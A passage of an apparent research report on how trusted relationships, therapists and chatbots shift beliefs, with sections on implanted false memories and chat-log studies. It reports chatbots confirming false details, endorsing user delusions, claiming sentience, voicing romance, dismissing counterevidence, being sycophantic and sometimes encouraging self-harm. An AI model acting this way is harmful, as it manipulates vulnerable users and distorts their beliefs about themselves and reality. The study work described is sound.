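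Another way to detect influence is to change one person's attitude and see whether the attitudes of the people they live with change too. *Contagion in social attitudes about prejudice* (2018) used data from an experiment by Broockman and Kalla in Miami. Canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps about prejudice against transgender people or, in the control group, about recycling. The follow-up surveys also included 191 people who lived with these voters but had not spoken to the canvassers.

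Across all these housemates, most effects were indistinguishable from chance. Those within 25 years of the voter's age were more likely to be partners, siblings or friends, and their attitudes were more favourable than the control group's by 0.45 standard deviations after three weeks and 0.51 after six. These are large effects for a conversation that people heard about second-hand, and they come from only about 100 people. The estimates were also not statistically significant without adjustment for earlier attitudes and other characteristics. Still, the experiment provides evidence that surveys of married couples cannot, because it randomly chose which households heard the message.

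### The Bennington studies

In the 1930s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb began studying the political attitudes of women at Bennington College in Vermont. The study eventually spanned more than 50 years. Many of the women came from conservative families to a small, liberal community. Fluit and colleagues recount that the women became more liberal at college and remained so decades later. The change was smaller, and sometimes reversed, among women who married conservative men.

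This is a much more lasting change than most chatbot experiments have found, but it came from a community of teachers, friends and admired older students rather than from one trusted adviser. The women were also at an age when political opinions are often unsettled, and the 1930s changed the politics of many Americans who never went to Bennington.

The marriages suggest that people keep a new view more easily when those around them share it. However, the women chose their husbands, and some who were already becoming more conservative may have preferred conservative men. In that case, their marriages would be partly a result of their change in views.

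### How far marriage is a guide to chatbots

For a couple who start 40 points apart, a shift of 8 to 16 points over about a decade is noticeable but leaves them far from complete agreement. The relationship itself would account for only part of that shift, because spouses also repeat arguments and pass on news. If decades of trust have no larger effect than this, there is little reason to expect a few months with a chatbot to make its arguments several times more persuasive.

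Spouses seldom try systematically to persuade each other. Among the married people Jennings and Stoker surveyed in 1997, 15% said they frequently talked about politics with their spouse, and 43% said they seldom or never did. A chatbot instructed to persuade could raise a subject often and answer each objection with new facts. It can also be available for every decision, including ones a person wouldn't discuss at home. Studies of spouses may therefore be a better guide to how trust affects beliefs than to the total influence of a chatbot that people consult all day.

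Most couples also have few political disagreements. University of Michigan's *Love aligns most couples share political beliefs but few bridge partisan divide* (2024) reports that fewer than 8% of couples consisted of a Democrat and a Republican. The average effect of marriage on political beliefs could therefore be small even if spouses strongly influence each other when they disagree. But couples who stay together despite such a difference may be unusually good at living with it.

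Other differences make spouses more influential than chatbots. Spouses share a home, friends and often children, and may change their views to avoid conflict. Fluit and colleagues say partners influence each other's politics partly because of this wish for harmony and the need for a shared view of the world. People who disagree with a chatbot don't have to share a household with it. A sycophantic chatbot may also concede first, which would remove any pressure on the user to compromise.

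Spouses also have their own views and influence each other's, as in the model of anchored mutual influence. When the disagreeing partners in the earlier example moved to 40 and 60, their average stayed at 50. A chatbot could move a user just as far while staying at 70, so it could shift average opinion even if its influence were no stronger than a spouse's.

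## False memories formed in therapy

In the 1980s and 1990s, some psychotherapy patients came to believe that a parent or other relative had abused them in childhood, although they had no memory of it when therapy began. They apparently acquired this belief from a therapist they trusted, within months or a few years. Spouses, by comparison, seem to change each other's political views only modestly over decades. Some patients broke with their families or went to court, and some later concluded that the abuse had never happened. If therapists caused these beliefs, they changed what patients believed about their own past, which most of us think we know better than anyone else does.

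Many memories of childhood abuse are accurate, including some that people recall only after a long delay. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2025), in *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse*, describe two ways this can happen. A child may not understand that an act is abuse until many years later. Other people talk about the abuse, forget that they did, and feel when they remember it that they had never known about it. In a French survey of 3,346 people, about a third of those who reported recovered memories said they had always had the memory but had come to see it differently. Of the memories that people had been unaware of, 90% came back outside therapy. A delay is therefore not evidence that a memory is false or that a therapist suggested it.

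The controversy was about memories that appeared after a therapist looked for them. Many therapists believed in repression, the theory that the mind unconsciously blocks traumatic memories, which keep causing symptoms until therapy uncovers them. Memory researchers objected that people generally remember traumatic events well, and that the methods for uncovering hidden memories could create false ones. The dispute, known as the memory wars, continues. According to *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs*, 61% of clinical psychologists surveyed in the 1990s believed in repression, compared with 76% of those surveyed since 2010.

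### How therapy could create a memory

Typically, a patient arrived with depression or an eating disorder, and a therapist who expected to find hidden abuse proposed forgotten abuse as the cause. Otgaar and colleagues report a survey by Harold Lief and Janet Fetkewicz of 40 people who had retracted their memories of abuse. Of these, 33 said the therapist had suggested abuse before they remembered any. The theory was also hard for patients to dispute, because someone who had repressed abuse would not remember it.

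The therapist then returned to the suggestion in session after session, over many weeks or even years. *False memories in forensic psychology* lists techniques such as hypnosis, direct questions about the supposed trauma, and guided imagery, in which the patient pictures a scene with the therapist's help. Of the 40 people in the survey, 28 had also read *The Courage to Heal*, a self-help book that listed symptoms said to indicate repressed abuse.

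Someone who has pictured a scene many times may later find it familiar and detailed, and mistake it for something that happened. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), in *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, describe a three-step theory in which a person accepts that an event is plausible, constructs an image or story of it, and then wrongly attributes that image to experience. A therapist could encourage the first step by saying that abuse is common among people with the patient's symptoms, and the second by using guided imagery.

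An experiment by Ira Hyman and Joel Pentland supports the idea that imagination contributes to false memories. They told each of 65 students a false story about having spilt a punchbowl at a wedding as a child. Brewin and Andrews (2016), in their review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, report that 36% of the students who used guided imagery developed some recollection of the event, compared with 12% of those who only thought about it.

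Other people could then make the new belief harder to doubt. In group therapy, patients heard similar stories from people who had reason to believe the patients' own. Some patients who later retracted their memories said their therapist had come to act like a new family. Patients who broke with the relatives they had accused also lost contact with the people most likely to dispute the belief, some of whom could have offered evidence against it.

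Lynn Price Gondolf, one of the first people to publicly withdraw such an accusation, had told her therapist that an uncle repeatedly raped her when she was a child. The therapist thought this could not fully explain symptoms as severe as hers and kept suggesting that her parents had abused her too, which she came to believe. Years later, while seeing another therapist and attending a drug rehabilitation programme, she concluded that her parents had done nothing, but she was too ashamed to contact them for another two years. Her case shows that the same person can have both true and false memories, so it is a mistake to sort patients by which kind they have.

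It is hard to establish how much this depended on trust. Joseph de Rivera classified the experiences of 56 people who had retracted their memories. The largest group, 23 people, were best described as having trusted the therapist completely as an authority and stopped making their own judgements. Another ten had mainly been looking for a story that explained their problems, which the therapist helped to write. Two had mainly adopted the role of a survivor, and the rest combined these patterns. Patients who badly want an explanation may accept one from a therapist even if they have known them for only a week.

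### A court case and patients' own accounts

The best-known court case is *Ramona v. Isabella*. Holly Ramona, a Californian student, sought treatment for bulimia and depression around 1990. Her counsellor, Marche Isabella, told her and her mother that incest was the usual cause of bulimia. Holly came to believe that her father had sexually abused her, and a psychiatrist interviewed her under sodium amytal, a sedative wrongly reputed to be a truth serum. Her father, Gary Ramona, sued, and in 1994 a jury found the therapists negligent and awarded him $500,000. It was the first lawsuit against a therapist over implanted memories, and the first malpractice case of this kind brought by someone who wasn't the patient. The verdict did not establish whether the abuse had happened, and Holly stood by her accusation.

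Larger surveys also suggest that therapy plays a role. In the two earliest surveys that Otgaar and colleagues review, all the respondents had withdrawn their memories, and 19 of 20 people in one and 37 of 40 in the other said they had recovered them in therapy. A survey of 1,847 families who said they had been falsely accused found that 86% of the accusers were in therapy when they made the accusation, and that 92% of the accusations involved repressed memories. Only 8% of the accusers had withdrawn their accusations.

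Both groups had reasons to blame therapists. Accused parents would rather believe that a therapist misled their child than that they were guilty or their child was lying, and people who have withdrawn an accusation may prefer to see it as someone else's idea. A withdrawal can also be mistaken, if family pressure or the wish to reconcile leads someone to give up a true memory. What these people say about their therapy relies on memories of events from years before. Therapists' notes have provided additional evidence of suggestion in some cases, but usually nobody can check these accounts.

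A few cases have firmer evidence. In 1991 a court sentenced Melvin Quinney to 20 years in prison, largely on the testimony of his ten-year-old son, John Parker. John had at first denied any abuse, but relatives, friends and psychologists kept suggesting that his father had abused him. He withdrew the accusation in 2014 and helped get his father exonerated in 2023. Almost every adult John knew was pressuring him, so his case doesn't isolate a therapist's influence either.

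Accounts of how people gave up these beliefs suggest what keeps such a belief in place. In a survey, 20 people reported more social pressure when they recovered the memories than when they withdrew them, and withdrawal took longer. People most often cited outside evidence, such as a media report about a similar case, as their reason for doubting their memories. Someone can decide that an event never happened and still seem to remember it. In one study, people's average rating of their belief in the event fell from 6.1 to 2.6, but the strength of the recollection didn't change significantly.

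#### How common was it?

Surveys of people who withdrew their memories of abuse cannot show how often therapy produced false ones, because they leave out people whose therapists suggested abuse but who never came to remember any. Lawrence Patihis and Mark Pendergrast came closer to measuring this by surveying 2,326 American adults who were not selected for having made or withdrawn an accusation. Nine per cent said a therapist had discussed the possibility of repressed abuse with them, and 5% said that in therapy they had recovered memories of abuse they did not have before.

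*Tilting at Windmills*, a critique of such research, gives the first figure as 7% after adjustment and argues that both figures are hard to interpret. The survey didn't ask whether the therapist or the patient had raised the subject, or whether they discussed it before or after the memory returned. Of those who recovered memories, 74% mentioned emotional abuse and 42% sexual abuse. Emotional abuse may be especially open to the reinterpretation that Otgaar and colleagues describe, in which an adult comes to see a remembered event differently. Both the discussions and the recovered memories were more common in the 1990s than later, which fits the view that therapists of that period had an effect, but the 5% is not an estimate of false memories.

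### Lost in the mall

Researchers who invent an event for an experiment have better grounds for thinking that a memory of it is false. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell did this in 1995 with 24 people. A relative of each participant supplied three true childhood stories, along with details that made a fourth, invented story convincing. In the invented story, the participant got lost in a shopping mall for a long time at about age five, cried, and got back to the family with an elderly woman's help. Participants wrote down what they remembered of all four events and were then interviewed twice, a week or two apart. About 25% came to remember the invented event partly or fully.

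Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 123 people, a plan registered in advance and clearer rules for classifying memories. Drouin and colleagues report that coders judged 35% of participants to have a false memory by the second interview, though only 8% of participants had a full one. The share rose between the written answers and the second interview. Participants were more cautious than the coders. Only 14% said they remembered getting lost, but another 52% believed it had happened.

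#### How many of these were real false memories?

Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin reanalysed the transcripts and argued that the true rate of false memories could be as low as 4%. They checked the 43 participants with supposed false memories for six core details of the invented story, such as the crying and the elderly woman. On average, these participants recalled only about one and a half of the six, even counting uncertain or altered versions. About half described a similar experience, such as getting lost somewhere else, that might have happened without a relative knowing about it.

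Loftus and her colleagues replied that real childhood memories are also full of errors and borrowed details, so a false memory that includes pieces of real experience is still false. Murphy and a co-author objected to the choice of the six core details. One was the participant's age, which none of the people with full false memories mentioned but which counted as much as getting lost.

The same researchers had already disagreed about the wider literature. In their 2016 review, Brewin and Andrews put the average rate of full false memories at 15%. Nash, Wade and colleagues replied in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* (2016) that this was too low and that no experiment could establish an upper limit on the rate, because false memories become richer and more common with each interview. Brewin and Andrews answered in *False Memories and Free Speech*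 that 15% was an average for full memories, and that a separate analysis by Alan Scoboria and colleagues had put a similar share, 20%, in its two strictest categories.

Scoboria and colleagues applied one coding scheme to 423 memory reports from eight experiments. By their broader count, 30.4% were false memories, and in another 23% the person accepted to some degree that the event had happened. The false-memory rate rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included personal details and an imagination exercise but no photograph of the event, according to the summary in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). Personal details and imagination exercises were also common in the disputed therapy.

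| Analysis | What counted | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Loftus and Pickrell | Partial or full memory | 25% |
| Murphy and colleagues | Partial or full memory | 35% |
| Murphy and colleagues | Full memory | 8% |
| Murphy and colleagues | Participant said they remembered it | 14% |
| Andrews and Brewin, same data | Stricter test of content | Perhaps as low as 4% |
| Brewin and Andrews, review | Full memory | 15% |
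| Scoboria and colleagues, eight experiments | False memory, one coding scheme | 30% |

Most of the disagreement is about how vivid and complete a recollection must be to count as a memory. For a question about influence, belief matters at least as much, since a person can accuse a parent or break off contact without picturing the event clearly. Two-thirds of the participants in the 2023 experiment believed the story. This was often reasonable, because they thought it came from a close relative who had been there, and young children do get lost in shops.

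The experiment therefore depended on trust. The interviewer was a stranger, but participants were told that the story came from a parent or sibling. A therapist who suggested abuse had no relative to vouch for it, and the relatives who might have witnessed it usually denied it.

#### Do the results apply to abuse?

Critics doubt that results about getting lost in a shop apply to abuse, because getting lost is mild and common, and some experiments support them. In one by Kathy Pezdek and colleagues, 3 of 20 participants accepted a false story about getting lost, and none accepted one about an enema. But a therapist who describes hidden abuse as a common cause of a patient's symptoms makes abuse seem more plausible to the patient.

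People can also form false memories of frightening events. Stephen Porter and colleagues suggested to 77 students that they had experienced an event such as a serious animal attack or an accident. They pressed those who remembered nothing and told them to think about the event every night. Over three interviews, 26% formed a complete false memory and another 30% a partial one. A later study by Julia Shaw and Porter reported that 70% of students falsely remembered committing a crime as teenagers. When other researchers counted only students who remembered the crime, excluding those who believed it had happened or speculated about it, the figure fell to between 26% and 30%.

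No researcher could ethically try to implant a memory of sexual abuse by a parent, so experiments will have to keep using less shocking events. They may overestimate the risk for that reason, and because participants have little to lose by contradicting them. They may also underestimate it, because participants have only two or three interviews, whereas a therapy client may be distressed, looking for an explanation, and in treatment for a year. The experiments show that a few conversations can give some people a false belief about their own past. None of them varied the length of the relationship with the interviewer, so they can't show how much more a long one would add.

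### Chatbots that suggest false details

Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and divided them at random into four groups of 50. One group had no interview. The other three answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question asked about a security camera where the robbers had "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. One group answered on a form and another typed answers to a chatbot with a fixed script. The last group talked to a version of GPT-4 that gave feedback on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to confirm false answers to the misleading questions and add detail.

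Afterwards, everyone answered questions about what they had seen. The table shows how often participants reported the five false details.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference of about 10 points between them on the first day comes from the feedback. The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the written form, which suggests that a chat window alone adds little to the effect of a misleading question.

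In one exchange, a participant correctly doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match its records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing one. Sycophancy cannot explain this result, because the chatbot contradicted a correct memory. It supported the false detail whatever the person said, much as a therapist committed to a theory might.

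Chan and colleagues emphasise that the number of false memories in the GPT-4 group stayed constant for a week. But the number nearly doubled in the group that had no interview, perhaps because the first set of memory questions had introduced the false details. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from 25.6 points to 16.4, or 64% of its original size. The study also counted any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale as a false memory, so some may have been weak guesses.

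*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested whether false information could distort people's memory of something they had read. Its 180 participants each read an article, such as one on shoplifting in Britain. They then read an honest or misleading summary, discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, or did neither. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled more false points than any other group. According to the abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this smaller increase was not statistically significant. Each group had only 36 people, and the experiment doesn't show whether the errors lasted, because participants answered the memory questions straight away.

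A chatbot without misleading instructions can be a good interviewer. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, 78 children aged six to eight watched a video and answered questions from ChatGPT or a person. ChatGPT's questions led to less false information overall, but only because it asked fewer questions. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, found that people who first gave a brief account to a chatbot remembered more in a later interview. What a chatbot suggests and whether it confirms mistakes seem to matter more than the fact that it is a chatbot.

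#### What the chatbots had in common with therapists

The misleading chatbots and the therapists both introduced an idea and treated agreement as confirmation. Both also seemed authoritative. Chan and colleagues presented their chatbot as an "AI police chatbot", and it referred to records that the participant couldn't see. How trustworthy participants found the AI did not predict how many false memories they formed, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest link.

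Participants in the experiments had never met the chatbot and talked to it for 10 to 20 minutes about strangers in a video, whereas therapy patients had months to build trust in their therapists. The participants also had no reason to want the false detail to be true, and believing it had no consequences for them. A patient who accepted a therapist's suggestion might gain an explanation for years of unhappiness but lose a family. Experiments on advice suggest that people don't learn to distrust a misleading adviser without feedback, and patients in therapy rarely find out whether a memory from long ago is accurate.

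An ordinary chatbot also doesn't start from a theory that its users were abused, so the greater risk is probably that a user reads about repressed memories and asks whether abuse could explain their anxiety. A sycophantic chatbot may agree, and if the user asks for help picturing what happened, it may describe a scene. If the chatbot has stored memory, its software could also save a guess as a fact about the user, and the chatbot might mention it weeks later as something the user had said. No experiment has tested this sequence.

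If a popular chatbot did tend to give such explanations, it could spread them further than any one therapist could. *The Courage to Heal* gave patients of many therapists the same list of symptoms, and a chatbot could similarly give millions of users the same explanations. In therapy, other clinicians could at least disagree, and a second therapist sometimes persuaded a patient to reconsider.

Chatbots have one advantage over therapists of that period because their conversations usually leave a complete transcript. Patients and therapists could argue for years about who first mentioned abuse. NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a screenwriter who came to half-believe ChatGPT's claims about her past lives over two months but insists she never asked for them. In a case like hers, anyone with the full transcript could check whether she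 or the chatbot raised the idea and how often the chatbot repeated it.

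## Records of real conversations with chatbots

Records of real conversations show how people talk to chatbots when no researcher is paying them. These users chose the chatbot, brought it their own problems and lived with the results. Some kept returning for years, far longer than any trial has lasted.

A chat log can't show what the same person would have believed without the chatbot. Someone who grows more suspicious of a neighbour over six months of conversations might have done so anyway. Logs also miss what users don't type, such as when they drop a belief without mentioning it or act on one long after the last message. Logs are therefore better evidence of how chatbots respond to people's beliefs than of whether the responses change those beliefs.

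### Nineteen users who reported harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose relatives said so. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news reports. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The 11 logs with dates each cover between 346 and 1,006 days. Of the messages with a recorded model, 81% were from chats with GPT-4o.

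Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. After the chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. These users don't seem to have started out with such beliefs, so the chatbot probably did more than strengthen existing beliefs.

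The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as declaring love or dismissing counterevidence. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored how well each message fitted each relevant code. To check Gemini's scores, three people judged each of 560 sampled messages. The table shows some of the codes, with rates averaged across the 19 users. The last column shows how often most of the human judges agreed when Gemini applied the code.

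| What the message did | Share of chatbot's or user's messages | Human judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
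| User endorsed a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

Gemini applied the codes too freely. In the half of the check that used random messages, it found a match in 49 cases, while the human judges found one in only 25. The results on sentience and romance are fairly reliable, but the result on grand significance is not, and the judges often disagreed with each other about it too.

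Moore and colleagues classify more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic in one part of the paper and more than 80% in another. Both figures include messages that restate what the user said, which a good listener also does. They didn't code logs from ordinary users for comparison. GPT-4o may have affirmed most of its users about as often. In that case, affirmation alone can't explain why these 19 users came to harm.

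#### Which messages went with longer conversations

After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. These messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted them. The pattern could also arise if users who fell in love with their chatbot had longer conversations in general, because the analysis didn't compare each user only with themselves.

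Users often seem to have influenced what the chatbots said. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. But chatbots also resisted correction. When one user presented articles and comments from acquaintances to challenge the chatbot's claims about sentience, the chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something others had tried to suppress.

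Of the 14 users with more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their recorded history, and five had it in the first 14%. The longest conversation isn't necessarily the one in which a belief formed, but this pattern isn't evidence that users simply became more absorbed with every month of use.

The chatbots also responded inconsistently to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in just over half of cases. Gemini classified about 10% of the responses as encouraging or facilitating self-harm, but the human judges agreed with that label for only 3 of the 10 sampled messages that had received it. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

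This sample of 19 users cannot show how common such harm is, because it includes only people who reported harm. The researchers also excluded logs without signs of delusions, so all the remaining logs were certain to contain them.

### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

Estimating how common these conversations are requires a sample that wasn't selected for harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, and for ones where users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

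About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe cases of handing over judgements or decisions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

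A conversation could count as having this potential even if the user believed none of it. The researchers therefore also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may not return to tell the chatbot. However, the model could not check users' stories. A true account of being stalked can look like a delusion, so some of the beliefs that appeared distorted may have been accurate.

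The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. The filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of a problem.

Most of the potential distortion looked like amplification, in which Claude validated what the user already thought, and Claude rarely made things up. Users typically sought this validation and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated, as expected from the sycophantic loop. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt, which neither Claude nor the user could observe. When users left moral judgements or decisions to Claude, however, the problem usually stayed at about the same level throughout the conversation.

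#### Attachment and users' ratings

In the study, conversations in which users seemed more attached to Claude had more potential for distortion. Among conversations where that potential was at least moderate, those in which users seemed more attached were also more likely to contain signs that distortion had occurred. Attachment and treating Claude as an authority were most strongly associated with those signs.

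Relational influence could produce this pattern in a large sample, but there are other explanations. The same model rated both attachment and distortion from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation may have scored high on both. People in a crisis may also become attached more quickly and accept a mistaken explanation more readily. The researchers couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next, so they don't know whether attachment came before the distorted beliefs.

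Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The thumbs-up rate was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, probably because these signs often included regret. A company that trains on such ratings would therefore get little warning from them that users had adopted false beliefs.

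The proportion of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including in conversations about the riskiest subjects. New Claude models came out around the time of the sharpest rise, but the people giving feedback may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, users could have less reason to rate ordinary tasks, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

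#### A later sample on personal advice

Anthropic sampled another million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that users sought personal advice in about 6% of these, which would be roughly 38,000 conversations. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the advice conversations and relationships for 12%.

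A classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted by Willison (2026), the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the advice conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. This fits the idea that sycophancy is worst where answers are hard to check. The same difficulty affects the classifier, which may lack the information to tell whether the user deserved Claude's support. Anthropic reports that the rate in relationship advice halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so figures like these can go out of date within months.

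### From a weekly rate to a number of people

OpenAI's estimates count users rather than conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Platformer applied these rates to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time:

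800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania

The same calculation gives 1.2 million people with signs of heightened attachment. Some people may be in both groups.

OpenAI warns that it has to accept false positives to detect such rare cases. Suppose the true rate of psychosis or mania were only 0.03%, and the system caught 90% of those users but wrongly flagged 0.04% of everyone else. It would still report about 0.07%, but 60% of the users it flagged would be false positives. The true number of users with symptoms would be 240,000. If the system instead missed most people with symptoms, the true number could be well above 560,000. OpenAI's post gives no error rates that would help show which is more likely.

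Even a perfect count wouldn't show how many people became ill because of ChatGPT. Schizophrenia affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so any service with 800 million users will have many who experience psychosis for other reasons. To estimate ChatGPT's contribution, researchers would need to know whether symptoms begin or worsen more often among its users than among similar people who don't use it. A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year, because it may count many of the same people each week or mostly new ones.

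The attachment figure is similarly hard to interpret. It covers users who show signs such as exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of real-world relationships. These users may have fewer people to correct a mistaken belief, but OpenAI didn't report whether they were more likely to adopt ChatGPT's views. The figure also leaves out people who follow ChatGPT's advice closely without being emotionally attached to it.

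### Replika users on Reddit

None of these company figures compares users with similar people who didn't use the chatbot. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, using public Reddit posts. They identified 3,451 people who wrote phrases such as "my Replika" and collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

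One comparison group had posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, another in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third in forums about films or cute animals. The researchers used people's earlier posts to estimate how likely each person was to start posting about Replika, then compared people with similar probabilities. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 people in the voice-assistant group, and between 5,849 and 6,770 in each of the other two groups.

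They then subtracted each comparison group's change from the change among Replika users, a method called difference-in-differences, which removes differences between groups that stay the same over time, such as a tendency to write gloomily. The researchers trained classifiers on mental health forums to recognise language that suggests loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. All three kinds of language increased among Replika users relative to every comparison group. Replika users also wrote more about relationships with other people.

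Much of the difference in loneliness seems to come from the comparison groups, whose average scores fell by 0.30 to 0.47 while Replika users' hardly changed (+0.03). Replika may have prevented a similar drop among its users. But a bereavement or divorce could also lead someone to try Replika and keep them lonely for a year. Matching on earlier posts can't rule this out, because a sudden loss may not show up in them.

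The forums could also affect the results. Someone who joins a Replika forum gains a place to discuss loneliness, and may write about it more without feeling any lonelier. Some people may also have used Replika for months before their first post there. Part of its effect would then already be present in the "before" year, and the study would underestimate it.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 American users of AI companions, selected from 573 responses. They describe users moving from curiosity to emotional reliance, and in some cases to a bond they feared losing. One man talked to a chatbot playing a celebrity whose constant positivity reminded him of his late partner. Others valued a companion that never judged them. Users may confide more in such a companion, but they may also hear fewer objections to bad ideas.

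The study measured the language of distress, so it would not have detected whether someone's Replika had changed their politics, religion or opinion of a relative.

### When companies change the chatbot

A company can change a chatbot for millions of people on the same day. Users don't choose the timing, so a shift in their behaviour immediately afterwards is better evidence of cause than a pattern in ordinary chat logs. Researchers call this a natural experiment. The evidence is best when some users get the change and similar users don't.

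In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared posts in a user community before and after the removal. Many users reacted as if their companion had become someone else, and mourned it. The paper also tested this explanation in controlled experiments. The mourning is strong evidence of attachment, since people don't usually grieve when an app loses a feature. In the Reddit study, Yuan and colleagues found more grief-related language among Replika users than in the comparison groups. Some of it may have been about the update, since their search for Replika users began in January 2023.

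#### Memory and flattery in April 2025

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. The feature went first to paying users outside the UK and most of Europe, so researchers could have compared whether American subscribers began to rely on ChatGPT more than British ones did. But OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April and started to withdraw it three days later. Any change in users' behaviour in late April could therefore reflect the memory feature, the increased flattery or both.

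Public reactions to the update show that many people notice a sudden increase in flattery and dislike it. They are weaker evidence of how people respond to a chatbot that has flattered them mildly from the start, because those users have no earlier version to compare it with. The complaints also came from people who recognised the flattery, so they probably underrepresent users who were persuaded by it, such as anyone who stopped taking medication because the chatbot praised the idea.

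A few days of extreme sycophancy could still reveal how quickly flattery affects beliefs. Researchers would need to know what the same users believed before, during and after the update, ideally including some who didn't open ChatGPT that week. The public complaints don't show this.

#### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

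These users still had the same app and could read their old conversations, but many felt that a different character was now answering. They seem to have been attached at least partly to GPT-4o's manner rather than to the record of what they had told it. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports this, since friendliness affected the bond much more than memory did. However, the people who protested were self-selected, and some simply preferred GPT-4o's writing.

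GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed in more than warmth. In OpenAI's tests, clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. A user who missed GPT-4o may therefore have missed its friendliness, its tendency to agree, or both.

Attachment can also shape beliefs about the chatbot and its maker. Moore and colleagues describe users who feared that a company would erase their "conscious" chatbot and devised rituals to preserve it. Based on the logs, these fears seemed to the researchers to fuel delusions about AI developers. One user believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wanted revenge. Removing a model could therefore end its direct influence on a user but strengthen a belief that the relationship had helped create.

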